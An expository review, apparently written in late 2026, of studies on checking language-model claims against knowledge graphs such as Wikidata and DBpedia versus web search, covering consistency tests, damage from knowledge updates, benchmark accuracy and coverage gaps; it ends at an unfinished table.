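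The test of negation is also narrower than its name suggests. Ghosh and colleagues "negated" a fact by replacing its object with a false one, such as Warsaw with Paris as Curie's birthplace. A model that rejects both cities counts as inconsistent, even though she could logically have been born in a third. A test of real negation would use the statement "Curie was not born in Warsaw".

The study also shows that consistency can be poor evidence of accuracy. In one result, a model was fully consistent but only 25 percent accurate. A model could get this result by answering "true" to everything, which never breaks the "and" rule. If half of all single claims are true and they are paired at random, only a quarter of the "and" claims are true, so the model would get 25 percent of them right.

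Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested newer models in a different way. They generated statements from knowledge graphs and measured how plausible a model finds the word that completes each one. For example, "dog" should be a plausible ending for exactly one of "A golden retriever is a" and "A golden retriever is not a". If a model gives the two endings probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that exactly one holds is

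p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, the result is 0.82. If *q* is 0.8, the result falls to 0.26, which is worse than the 0.5 a model would get by giving both endings even odds. The 12 models scored above 0.5 on only 16 to 23 percent of the negation examples. They did about as badly on pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", scoring above 0.5 on 9 to 32 percent.

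Larger models sometimes did worse. On chains such as "a golden retriever is a dog, every dog is a mammal, so a golden retriever is a mammal", the share of examples on which Google's Gemma 3 models beat chance fell from 81 percent for the smallest model to 40 percent for the largest. The larger models tended to rate "a golden retriever is a dog" as more likely than "a golden retriever is a mammal", even though the second follows from the first. That breaks the rules of probability, but "dog" is also a more natural next word than "mammal". Richardson and colleagues adjust for competition between words and warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. They also tested the models before the training that turns them into chatbots, so a chatbot asked directly whether a golden retriever is a mammal might do much better.

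### How a changed fact damages its neighbors

Developers update a model's knowledge by training it on new facts, which can damage answers that used to be right. To measure this damage, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. Starting from a set of reliable facts, a language model proposed more, and software kept only those it could verify against Wikidata. The graph has 432,562 relations between 100,015 entities. It includes only questions with one main answer, such as a country's capital, so that a different answer is a real error.

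The researchers then taught four open-weight models false facts, for example that Lyon is the capital of France. Each update used 150 questions and answers about the false fact and 500 about other subjects, meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Afterward they asked about facts one to five links away from the false one in the graph, using only questions the model had answered correctly before the update.

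About 36 percent of some 139,000 correct answers became wrong. The rate ranged from 21 percent for Gemma-4-31B-it to 52 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. A correct answer was more likely to become wrong if many other facts in the graph had the same answer, such as "United States". Similar names explained little of the increase in errors.

The training may have disturbed the model's knowledge quite generally, not only along the links. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-9B, 94 percent of correct answers flipped at one link from the false fact and 75 percent at five. In a graph with hubs such as the United States, five links can lead almost anywhere. Zhang and colleagues checked for a general decline with 50 unrelated questions, a small sample given the scale of the damage. Their scoring also required an exact match with an accepted name, so some flips may have been correct answers in an unexpected form. A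 true update may do less harm than a false one, because a false one conflicts with much of what the model has learned.

Training the model to keep its original answers to 100 questions about popular facts lowered the average flip rate in the Qwen test from 80 to 68 percent, which is still very high. Developers therefore need to test a model again after each update. They can use a knowledge base to find the facts connected to the one they changed, and they should also test popular facts that seem unrelated. Because an update is supposed to change some answers, they also need to check whether each changed answer became right or wrong, which they can do using Wikidata.

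### Does consistency indicate truth?

True statements never contradict one another, so a model that was always right would also be consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong. *Research Trends for the Interplay between Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (2024) notes that even a knowledge graph can be outdated but free of contradictions, and so have high consistency and low accuracy.

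Agreement between a model's answers is weaker evidence that they are correct when the model often repeats its mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then answers reworded versions of all 100, repeating 95 percent of its right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones.

| First answer | Repeated | Changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
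| Wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Of the 90 repeated answers, 76 are right, or 84 percent, which is only slightly better than the 80 percent the model achieved without the test. But 6 of the 10 changed answers were wrong at first, so a change raises the chance that the original answer was wrong from 20 to 60 percent. If the model repeated only 10 percent of its wrong answers, 97 percent of the repeated answers would be right. Agreement is therefore strong evidence only when errors are mostly random, because an error learned in training will tend to recur when the question is reworded.

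Even true and consistent claims can mislead. The position paper *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that people often infer more from a claim than it logically implies. For example, "Marsh's pottery had no fires after 1960" suggests that it had some before. If it had none, no consistency test would detect the false impression.

Consistency scores can also penalize a model for admitting its mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a model, after trying to write something that meets a criterion, judges that it succeeded. A model that writes something faulty therefore counts as inconsistent if it correctly says so and as consistent if it approves the mistake.

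The same problem arises when a model first dates Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics to 1911 and then corrects the date to 1903. A simple comparison finds a contradiction, and a developer who trained the model to avoid contradictions might teach it to keep the wrong date. The checker should record that the model withdrew the first claim and compare only the claims it has not withdrawn. It should also look up the new date, because a model can abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it.

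## How accurate the checks have proved in experiments

The reported accuracy of knowledge-base checks ranges from barely above chance to about 93 percent, and much of the difference comes from the choice of test claims. Accuracy rises when researchers leave out claims that nobody can settle. One checker scored well on a test where flagging every sentence would have scored slightly higher. In the most useful experiments, researchers check the same claims with a knowledge base and a web search, and the web search is more accurate.

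### Knowledge base or web search

Kolli and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, tested their hybrid system on 1,000 claims from FEVER. The system looks up the names in a claim in DBpedia and gives the five most relevant triples to GPT-4o mini to classify as supporting or refuting the claim. If the model labels the triples insufficient, the system turns the claim into three to five web searches and gives the model the best snippets. The researchers also tested each half alone.

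With DBpedia alone, precision was 0.944 and recall 0.734. These figures appear to be averages over true and false claims, so they don't measure only how well the system catches false ones. DBpedia's verdicts were right 94.4 percent of the time, and it gave the right verdict on 73.4 percent of all claims, so it must have given a verdict on about 78 percent. Out of 1,000 claims, that is roughly 734 right verdicts, 44 wrong ones and none for the other 222. This agrees with the researchers' report that the full system turned to the web in about 23 percent of cases.

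Web search alone had a precision of 0.912 and a recall of 0.908. Its verdicts were wrong slightly more often than DBpedia's, but it reached one on nearly every claim, so its F1 was 0.909 compared with DBpedia's 0.826. Using DBpedia first and the web second raised F1 only to 0.917, or to 0.927 when a different model judged the snippets. The margin of error on 1,000 claims is almost two percentage points, so part of that gain may be due to chance. The clearer benefit of starting with DBpedia is that more than three-quarters of the claims needed no web search, and a reviewer can trace their verdicts to particular triples.

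Gong and colleagues made a similar comparison in March 2026 using GPT-4o and Wikidata. They used FEVER and three other datasets: HOVER, LIAR-New and AVeriTeC. HOVER's claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, LIAR-New's are recent claims from PolitiFact, and AVeriTeC's come from the web. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true claims the checker accepts and the share of false claims it rejects. Guessing scores 50 percent on this measure.

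| Test | Model alone | Knowledge base | Web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Kolli and colleagues (F1 × 100) | 80.1 | 82.6 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| FEVER, Gong and colleagues | 55.3 | 72.3 | 79.6 | 85.4 |
| HOVER | 63.8 | 56.3 | 66.2 | 66.6 |
| LIAR-New | 60.1 | 61.8 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| AVeriTeC | 61.5 | 63.4 | 72.4 | 69.4 |

Web search beat Wikidata by 7 to 10 points on all four datasets that Gong and colleagues used. On HOVER, GPT-4o did worse with Wikidata than with no evidence at all, perhaps because it rejected true claims when there was no matching fact. Adding Wikidata to web search raised the score by almost six points on FEVER but barely raised it on HOVER and LIAR-New. On AVeriTeC it lowered the score by three points, though with only 465 claims that could be chance.

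The two FEVER rows also show why scores from different studies are hard to compare. Without any evidence, GPT-4o mini scored 80 in one study, while GPT-4o, the larger model, scored 55 in the other. The studies used different measures and samples, and probably different prompts. The gap of almost 25 points is about as large as the biggest gain from any single source in the table, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

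Gong and colleagues' full system, in which an agent chooses each next step, reached 91.9 percent on FEVER and 73.2 percent on AVeriTeC. When the agent used only Wikidata, it still scored below the simple web search on all four sets. The researchers did not run the agent with the web alone, so it is unclear how much Wikidata contributes to the full system. A rival system called FIRE, which searches the web in several rounds and uses no knowledge graph, scored 90.6 percent on FEVER.

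The paper gives two different scores for the full system on each of the other two sets. On LIAR-New, the system scored 81.3 percent in the main comparison and 70.8 percent in the test of its parts. FIRE scored 72.8 percent, so the full system is either 8.5 points ahead or 2 points behind.

In the TU Wien thesis *Large Language Model-based Knowledge Creation Verified by Knowledge Graphs and News Articles*, Wilberg (2025) tested claims about who holds senior posts at the largest US companies, a subject with simple, well-documented facts that might suit a knowledge base better. GPT-4.1 answered the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini checked the answers using Google Search and Wikidata. In a trial with 100 companies and three questions about each, the checker was 86.35 percent accurate with or without Wikidata.

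Wilberg had expected Wikidata to be good for checking facts that change over time, but its records of executives were often incomplete. The checker also used only four fixed queries, which sometimes failed to retrieve the data it needed. Better queries might have made Wikidata more useful, but they could not have filled the gaps in its records.

Web search has gaps too. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by language models, reports no usable web evidence for 28.2 percent of the subjects it calls "frontier", under strict rules about sources. Some of those subjects may not exist, because the models can invent entries.

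### Claims that nobody can settle

FEVER has a third label, "not enough information", for claims that the available evidence neither supports nor refutes. Kolli and colleagues removed these claims from their main test. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the system's accuracy on the remaining claims was 0.931. In a test that included the third label, it was 0.702.

Removing these claims makes the system look better than it is, because it is no longer tested on claims where it might give a verdict without good evidence. For example, DBpedia is unlikely to settle the earlier claim that Marie Curie kept radium by her bed, so the system would search the web and find many pages about Curie and radium. A careless judge could mistake one of them for support. A chatbot's answers contain many such claims, but a test that leaves them out can't reveal this mistake.

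The drop to 0.702 suggests the mistake is common. If a third of the claims in that test had the third label, and the system did as well as before on the others, it recognized only about a quarter of the claims it should have left undecided. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no proper way to handle missing evidence.

They also argue that the labels are part of the problem. They took 150 claims with the third label for which their system had consistently found evidence, and asked two people whether that evidence was sufficient. At least one of them said yes for over 70 percent of the claims. The argument is reasonable, since the web may contain evidence that FEVER's creators did not have. But requiring only one yes out of two is a lenient test, and the two people agreed only moderately (0.385 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test also covered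 only claims for which the system had found evidence, so the result doesn't apply to all claims with that label. The system's real three-way accuracy is probably somewhat above 0.702 and well below 0.931.

Gong and colleagues also removed claims without verifiable evidence. *DARE* (2026), a method for checking claims against a knowledge graph, continues this practice by allowing only two verdicts, supported and refuted.

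ClaimVer's test does include undecided claims. Dammu and colleagues used 1,677 claims from answers to ordinary questions, of which 1,068, or 64 percent, were labeled undecided in the reference data. Their best model, Solar-10.7B, was right 89 percent of the time, well above the 64 percent that a checker could get on the whole set by marking every claim undecided.

The 89 percent covers only 1,031 claims, because Dammu and colleagues scored a claim only if the model had marked out exactly the same words as the reference answer. Counting the other 646 as failures would lower accuracy to 55 percent. That would be too harsh, because there is often more than one sensible way to split a sentence, but the claims that a model splits in an unexpected way may also be the hardest to judge.

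Another problem is that GPT-4 wrote the reference labels, though Dammu and colleagues checked some by hand. They had also trained Solar-10.7B on labels from GPT-4, so the score partly measures how well the smaller model imitates GPT-4. Any mistake that GPT-4 made consistently would count as correct.

### Tests in which most of the text is false

A checker can look accurate when most of the sentences it checks are false. Haskins and Adams tested KEA Explain on 238 biographies written by GPT-3, which people had checked sentence by sentence. KEA Explain flagged 98.4 percent of the false sentences, with a precision of 73.4 percent and an F1 of 0.841. But 73 percent of the sentences were false, so a program that flagged every sentence would have a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 73 percent and an F1 of 0.844.

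KEA Explain had a balanced accuracy of 0.523, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Together with its recall, this implies that it passed only about 6 percent of the accurate sentences. Haskins and Adams chose the cutoff that gave the highest F1, and on this test, flagging almost every sentence produces a high F1. Other cutoffs would not have helped much, since precision stayed between about 0.75 and 0.8 over most of the range.

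SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies among a model's repeated answers and uses no outside facts, did better on the same biographies than KEA Explain's comparison with Wikidata, with a precision of 84.3 percent and a recall of 91.7 percent. KEA Explain did better when it compared news summaries with the original articles instead of Wikidata, with balanced accuracy of 0.761 on one set and 0.711 on another. Its method of comparing graphs therefore seems to work moderately well, which fits the researchers' suspicion that the problem is retrieval from Wikidata.

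Wilberg's full test shows how the share of false claims affects a better checker. It covered 1,489 claims about executives at 500 companies. The checker left 169 undecided and was right about 1,140 of the other 1,320, or 86.4 percent. The thesis gives precision and recall for each verdict, from which one can work out the approximate counts:

| GPT-4.1's answer | Checker accepted it | Checker rejected it | Total |
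|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 658 | 94 | 752 |
| Wrong | 86 | 482 | 568 |

GPT-4.1 gave the wrong name in 43 percent of these answers, according to Wilberg's reference list. The checker rejected 576 answers, and 84 percent of those were wrong.

Now suppose a newer model gives the wrong name only 5 percent of the time, while the checker performs as before. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker would catch 42 of the 50 wrong ones and also reject about 119 of the 950 right ones. Only 26 percent of its rejections would be correct. A developer who wants to use a checker on a good model therefore needs to know how often the checker rejects true claims, a rate many studies don't report directly.

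Wilberg's checker may be better than these counts suggest, because the reference list has errors. For example, GPT-4.1 named Ruth Porat as the chief financial officer of Alphabet. The checker rejected this because Anat Ashkenazi had taken over on July 31, 2024, but the list still had Porat, so the rejection counted as a mistake. Wilberg attributes such cases to the months between compiling the list in March 2025 and running the test that August, but this entry was already out of date in March.

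The checks were slow. Finding the claims in an answer took about 16 seconds, and checking each claim took another 55 seconds on average. The cost was 3 to 5 cents per answer.

### How well scores match clinicians' ratings

Experts can rate whole answers without a list of correct facts. Zhou and colleagues used this approach for FAITH, their medical checker, with 20 UK clinicians who each had at least five years of practice. They drew 16 questions from a medical dataset, each with an official answer, one from GPT-4o and one from Llama 3.1. Each clinician rated five answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance, potential harm and overall quality. At least two clinicians rated each answer, and the clinicians agreed fairly well, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

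FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, the highest of any method in the test. BLEU-4, an older measure that counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, had a correlation of only 0.081. FAITH's scores therefore account for just under half of the variation in the ratings, which makes them useful for sorting answers but too imprecise to replace a clinician.

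The sample was small, with at most 48 answers (three to each of 16 questions), so the correlation in a larger sample could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. The mix of sources may also have raised the correlation. The clinicians rated the official answers highest and Llama 3.1's lowest, so a score that only distinguished the three sources would correlate with the ratings even if it could not distinguish good GPT-4o answers from bad ones.

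In a second, larger test, FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with expert judgments of 345 clinical trial summaries written by three older models. When GPT-4o reworded an answer ten times, the scores typically varied by only about 1.4 percent of their average.

Zhou and colleagues asked clinicians to mark the most incorrect claim in each answer they rated below 5 for factuality. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, for an F1 of 0.62. In 83.6 percent of the answers, the marked claim was among the five with the lowest scores. How good that result is depends on the length of the answers, because a random ranking would put the marked claim in the lowest five 50 percent of the time for an answer with ten claims and 83 percent of the time for one with six.

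FAITH can also filter out answers that are likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues withheld between 5 and 50 percent of GPT-4o's answers to MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, starting with those that had the lowest FAITH scores. The remaining answers were more accurate than the full set. Withholding the answers GPT-4o was least certain about also helped, but less. This is good evidence that the scores contain information the model's own uncertainty does not.

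At the strictest setting, the filter leaves half the questions unanswered. Zhou and colleagues report that the average FAITH score of the remaining answers rose, but removing the lowest scores raises any average. As an alternative, they retrieved facts from the medical graph for the low-scoring questions and had GPT-4o answer them again. This improved both accuracy and the FAITH score. Here too, only the accuracy is independent evidence, because a model given facts from the graph will tend to produce answers that match it.

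Zhou and colleagues tested how much FAITH depends on its graph by damaging UMLS in three ways. They deleted 20 percent of the concepts at random, deleted 20 percent of the links, or added false links equal to 20 percent of the existing ones. Deleting concepts and adding false links both made the results worse. The researchers mention no such effect from deleting links, probably because UMLS has about seven links per concept and FAITH could often find another path. Real gaps are less evenly spread. If UMLS has few links for a rare disease, losing some of them could leave FAITH with no path.

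Replacing UMLS with either of two other medical graphs also changed FAITH's performance, but FAITH still ranked the five tested models in the same order. The choice of graph therefore affects comparisons between models less than verdicts on single claims, because many of the errors in those verdicts affect all the models alike.

### Ranking 25 models with questions from Wikidata

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used Wikidata to rank models. The software picks a random item and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. A filter first checks whether the answer is about the right subject by comparing it with the item's Wikipedia description. If it is, small language models check whether the answer contains each of the three stored facts.

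An answer earns one point for each fact, and declining to answer earns one point out of three. The overall score is the percentage of possible points, with an adjustment for difficulty. Each model took ten tests of 150 questions. The table shows six of the 25 models, with all figures in percent:

| Model | Overall score | Declined to answer | Wrong subject | Missing or wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
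| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4 | 63.7 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.6 | 0.3 | 10.8 | 28.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 54.4 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 2.5 | 60.2 | 51.7 |

Small models often described the wrong subject altogether. Large ones usually had the right subject but still missed details.

The overall score is a poor measure of honesty. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had almost the same error rates, but Claude scored 11 points lower, largely because it declined more than a third of the questions. At the bottom of the ranking, declining helps instead, since a model that declined every question would score about 33 percent, higher than six of the 25 models did.

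Robertson and colleagues had nine graduate students repeat 900 of the software's decisions. The students agreed with the fact check 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 79.2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge. They agreed with the subject filter less often, 78.0 percent of the time at the lenient setting the researchers preferred. The paper's summary reports 79.2 percent for the filter, which comes from a stricter setting that wrongly rejected many valid answers. At the lenient setting, the filter kept 95 percent of the answers the students judged to be on the right subject, but the students judged a third of all the answers it let through to be on the wrong one.

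The benchmark counts a missing fact as an error. An overview of Robin Williams that leaves out his children loses the same point as one that invents a child. This is a fair test of whether a model followed instructions, since the question asks for the fact, but it inflates the rate of false statements. By this count, about 40 percent of the answers from the stronger models contained exactly one "hallucinated" fact. Robertson and colleagues do not separate omissions from false statements, so the actual share of answers with a false statement could be much lower.

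The students also treated omissions and false statements alike, because they had to decide whether each stored fact was explicitly in the answer. Their agreement with the software therefore shows only that it is good at finding stated facts. A checker for ordinary chatbot answers would need a separate test of how well it recognizes false statements.

### The results together

The studies used different datasets and measures, so the table is not a ranking.

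| Study | What it tested | Models behind the main result | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH, Zhou and colleagues | Up to 48 medical answers, rated by 20 clinicians | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, as writers | Correlation of 0.696 with ratings | Few questions |
| Munich hybrid, Kolli and colleagues | 1,000 FEVER claims | GPT-4.1 mini | F1 of 0.931 with DBpedia and web | Accuracy of 0.702 with undecidable claims |
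| Wikidata and web, Gong and colleagues | 3,329 claims from four sets | GPT-4o | Web ahead of Wikidata by 7 to 10 points | Agent never tested with the web alone |
| ClaimVer, Dammu and colleagues | 1,677 claims from answers to questions | Solar-10.7B, trained on GPT-4's labels | 89 percent accuracy | Covers only 1,031 of the claims |
| KEA Explain, Haskins and Adams | 238 biographies | GPT-3, as the writer | Balanced accuracy of 0.523 | Flags nearly everything |
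| Vienna thesis, Wilberg | 1,489 claims about executives | GPT-4.1 | 86.4 percent accuracy on settled claims | Errors in the reference list |
| KGHaluBench, Robertson and colleagues | 25 models | GPT-5 had the top score | 87.7 percent agreement with people on facts | Counts omissions as errors |

All these models are older than those of late 2026. The newest, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and the three comparisons of a knowledge base with the web used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or smaller versions of them. A current model would probably write better queries and misread evidence less often, whichever source it used. It could also plan a web search over many steps, as FIRE does in a simple way, so there is no particular reason to expect the web's lead to have shrunk. Better queries cannot retrieve facts that the knowledge base lacks, and in the Munich test DBpedia got few claims wrong but left 22 percent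 unsettled, which was its main weakness.

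## Claims the knowledge base cannot check

DBpedia could not settle 22 percent of the claims in the Munich test. The share is probably higher for a chatbot's ordinary answers, which contain many claims that no lookup can settle. Better data would help with some of these, but others could never be expressed as database statements.

### Why a lookup finds nothing

| Gap | Example | Likely verdict |
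|---|---|---|
| The entity is missing | Helena Marsh, the invented potter | Undecided |
| The entity is there, but the statement is missing | Edith Frank's marriage to Otto Frank | Undecided |
| The fact is too recent | A company's new headquarters | Undecided, or wrongly contradicted |
| The claim does not fit a triple | "Curie kept working out of grief for Pierre" | Undecided |

Razniewski and colleagues give no real examples of missing entities in their survey, because whenever they had published one before, readers added the missing facts. Anyone can fill a single gap in minutes, but there are far too many for volunteers to fill. The survey also attributes gaps to incomplete sources, printed documents that nobody has digitized, and software that misses facts in the text it processes. A missing entity is the hardest gap to interpret, because when a checker finds no item for a potter, she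 may be obscure or the model may have invented her.

When a statement is missing from the knowledge base, the checker can still identify who the claim is about. In the example from Qudus and colleagues, Edith and Otto Frank both have items, and one sentence in Wikipedia would supply the missing statement that they were married.

Recent changes can do more harm, because the knowledge base may still hold the old value. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study that estimates the size of language models from how many obscure facts they know, checked its Wikidata questions against Wikipedia and primary sources. About 75 percent of the headquarters locations were out of date. Several years after the streaming company Roku moved to San Jose in 2019, Wikidata still placed it in Los Gatos, California, so a checker would have marked the correct answer as contradicted. The audit covered little-known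 facts, so the rate for famous companies is probably lower.

Many claims don't fit a triple. Wikidata has a property for a person's cause of death, but none for why Marie Curie kept working after her husband died. It can support "Pierre was older than Marie", because a checker can compare two birth dates, but not "Pierre was the better teacher". Advice such as "take this drug with food" depends on the patient. Quotations are hard to check too, since even a long list of a politician's remarks wouldn't show that the politician never said something else.

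Some claims need context that a triple alone does not include. *What a Publication Tells You* (2022) found a Wikidata statement that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, with a qualifier explaining that this was part of a conspiracy theory. Without the qualifier, the statement supports the falsehood. Rules that vary by place cause a similar problem. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks for its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Several models gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed among its four nations. A Wikidata statement could include the nation as a qualifier, but only if an editor had added it.

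### The errors in Full Fact's test

In another test, which Full Fact published in August 2026, Wikidata could have caught almost none of the errors. Full Fact's reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were fact-checking, once before publishing the fact-check and again afterward. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, counting an error once even when several models made it.

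Thirty-two of the 39 concern what a picture or video shows. Grok, for example, accepted an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as a real scene from an arson attack in London that March. Six more concern what someone said or did, or what a document proves. Only one, Grok's statement that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, contradicts the kind of fact that Wikidata stores. But a Wikidata snapshot from before Mamdani took office in January 2026 would have supported the error.

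Many of the other 38 involved events only days or weeks old, which were too recent for the knowledge base and did not fit well into a triple. Such errors can matter more than a wrong birthplace. Several were about the war with Iran, and others about supposed protests or unrest in British cities.

The ratio of 1 in 39 doesn't apply to chatbot answers in general. Full Fact chose claims that were already spreading online, which often involve fake or mislabeled pictures. It also listed only errors, so the list doesn't show how often the chatbots were right. OpenAI objected that the reporters had used its developer service instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app and had supplied links to social media posts rather than the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. These objections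 are good reasons to doubt that current chatbots make such errors as often, but they don't make the errors any easier to check against a knowledge base.

In a broader study of news questions, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union also found many faults that triples can't capture. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of more than 3,000 answers, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Sourcing problems affected 31 percent, factual inaccuracy 20 percent and missing context 14 percent. At least 25 percent of the answers therefore had a significant problem but no significant factual inaccuracy, and a perfect fact-checker would have passed them.

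### How much Wikidata leaves out

In principle, completeness is a simple ratio. For any kind of fact, such as the awards that Curie won, Razniewski and colleagues divide the number of true facts in the knowledge base by the number in the world:

completeness = true facts stored / all true facts

Measuring how complete a knowledge base is requires knowing how many true facts there are to record. That total is known for the member countries of the United Nations but rarely for a person's awards. For some properties, such as hobbies, it is not even well defined, so nobody can say how many hobbies Albert Einstein had besides playing the violin.

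Recoin, a tool that *SQuIREL* describes, avoids this problem by comparing an item with similar ones. It finds the five properties most common among those items that the item lacks, and subtracts their average frequency from 1. If 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 percent of other chemists have the five properties that a chemist's item lacks, the average is 60 percent and the item scores 0.4. The score helps editors look for gaps, but it can overstate completeness because a missing property hardly lowers the score when most chemists' items lack it too. Recoin also checks only whether a property is present, so one stored award counts as much as a full list.

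Wikidata lacks many basic statements about people. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) uses data on 6.5 million people, downloaded from Wikidata in August 2026. About 80 percent had a statement for sex or gender, but only 38 percent had one for citizenship, 36 percent for place of birth, and 1.2 percent for ethnic group. A checker can look up Marie Curie's birthplace, but the same query would return nothing for almost two-thirds of these people.

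Chatbot users probably ask more often about well-known people, whose items tend to be fuller, so Wikidata should be able to settle more than 36 percent of birthplace claims. Kronk's tests also showed that the gaps were systematic, with thinner coverage of some groups and places than others, so an average for all of Wikidata is a poor guide to any particular subject.

### Starting from what the model knows

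Researchers can estimate coverage for language models by counting how many of the models' own claims a reference source can settle. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) did this for entities in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. They asked GPT-5.1 for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about every entity in the answer, and repeated the process with each new entity. The software gave each entity an identifier and a short description to keep, for example, the city of Munich separate from the film *Munich*. The resulting knowledge base, GPTKB 2.0, took 70 days and $6,992 in fees to build and contained 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities.

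In a random sample of 1,000 entities, 368 had no Wikidata item. Human reviewers confirmed from web evidence that 90.5 percent of the missing entities were real, considered another 4.9 percent plausible, and found no evidence for the remaining 4.6 percent. About a third of the sample was therefore real but absent from Wikidata. A checker that treated a missing item as a sign that the entity was invented would be wrong about at least nine in ten of the missing entities.

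That third consists mostly of obscure entities. Of the entities missing from Wikidata, 89 percent appear fewer than five times in GPTKB 2.0. The collection has 309 separate entities called "Faculty of Law" and 113 called "Terminal 1", and few users ask about any of them. In *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), an earlier collection drawn from GPT-4.1, 57 percent of the subjects were missing from Wikidata. That version identified entities by name alone and probably counted many duplicates, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that Wikidata's coverage had improved.

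*LLMPEDIA* measured coverage for claims as well as entities. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, again starting with Bush and following the links in each article. Of 1,000 randomly sampled subjects, only 567 had a Wikipedia article. A second model took up to ten claims from each generated article and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. Wikipedia supported 68.4 percent of these claims, refuted 1.2 percent, and neither supported nor refuted 30.5 percent.

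If claims about the other 433 subjects also count as unsettled, only about 39 percent of all the claims could be settled using Wikipedia. The true figure may be higher, because the evidence for a claim is sometimes in an article on another subject. Wikidata has items for many subjects without a Wikipedia article, but it usually stores far fewer facts about each one, so it would probably cover these claims no better.

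Coverage fell quickly with distance from the starting point:

| Links from Vannevar Bush | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The claim percentages cover only subjects with a Wikipedia article, and the first row is based on only ten articles. Wikipedia also has gaps on famous subjects. In a separate test on its 1,000 most-edited articles, it left 13.3 percent of the model's claims unsettled.

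A September 2026 follow-up, also titled *LLMPEDIA*, reports a full audit of 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. It concludes that the model does not state more falsehoods about obscure subjects, because the share of refuted claims stays below about 2 percent. The evidence doesn't justify that conclusion, because a checker can refute a false claim only if someone has written down the right answer, which is less likely for obscure subjects. The 43 percent of claims left unsettled at six links could be nearly all true or contain many errors, and the audit's results would be much the same.

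The judging model's errors also make the refuted share uncertain. One person reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each type, and found 24 refuted claims where the model had found 33. The model wrongly marked some claims as refuted, but missed contradictions matter more because "unsettled" verdicts are much more common. If only 3 percent of those verdicts missed a contradiction, the refuted share would rise from 1.2 to about 2.1 percent.

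### What the gaps do to a check

As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and the knowledge base covers 60 percent each of the true and false claims. The checker flags 90 percent of the covered false claims and wrongly flags 3 percent of the covered true ones.

The knowledge base covers 30 of the 50 false claims, and the checker finds 27 of them. It also covers 570 of the 950 true claims, and the checker wrongly flags about 17. The checker therefore finds 90 percent of the false claims it can look up but only 54 percent of all false claims, and 17 of its 44 flags are mistakes. The knowledge base doesn't cover 20 of the 23 false claims the checker misses, so a perfect matching method would find only three more.

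The checker is still useful for sorting claims. It passes about 556 as supported, of which only three are false, an error rate of about 0.5 percent. The 400 undecided claims have an error rate of 5 percent, the same as the original 1,000. In this example, an "undecided" label gives no information about whether a claim is true, so readers should not take it as mild approval.

The knowledge base probably covers false claims less often than true ones. A single statement can confirm that someone won an award, but refuting a false claim about an award requires a complete list. Single-valued properties such as birthplace are an exception, because one recorded value is enough to refute a different one. Invented people have no item in the knowledge base, so claims about them can't be checked. Models also make more mistakes about obscure facts, which editors are less likely to have recorded.

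If *c* is the share of false claims that the knowledge base covers and *d* the share of those that the checker flags, it finds *c* × *d* of all falsehoods. Overall coverage depends mostly on the true claims, because there are so many more of them:

overall coverage = 0.95 × (coverage of true claims) + 0.05 × *c*

The table keeps the coverage of true claims at 60 percent and lowers *c*.

| Coverage of false claims | Overall coverage | Falsehoods found | False alarms | False claims among the undecided |
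|---|---|---|---|---|
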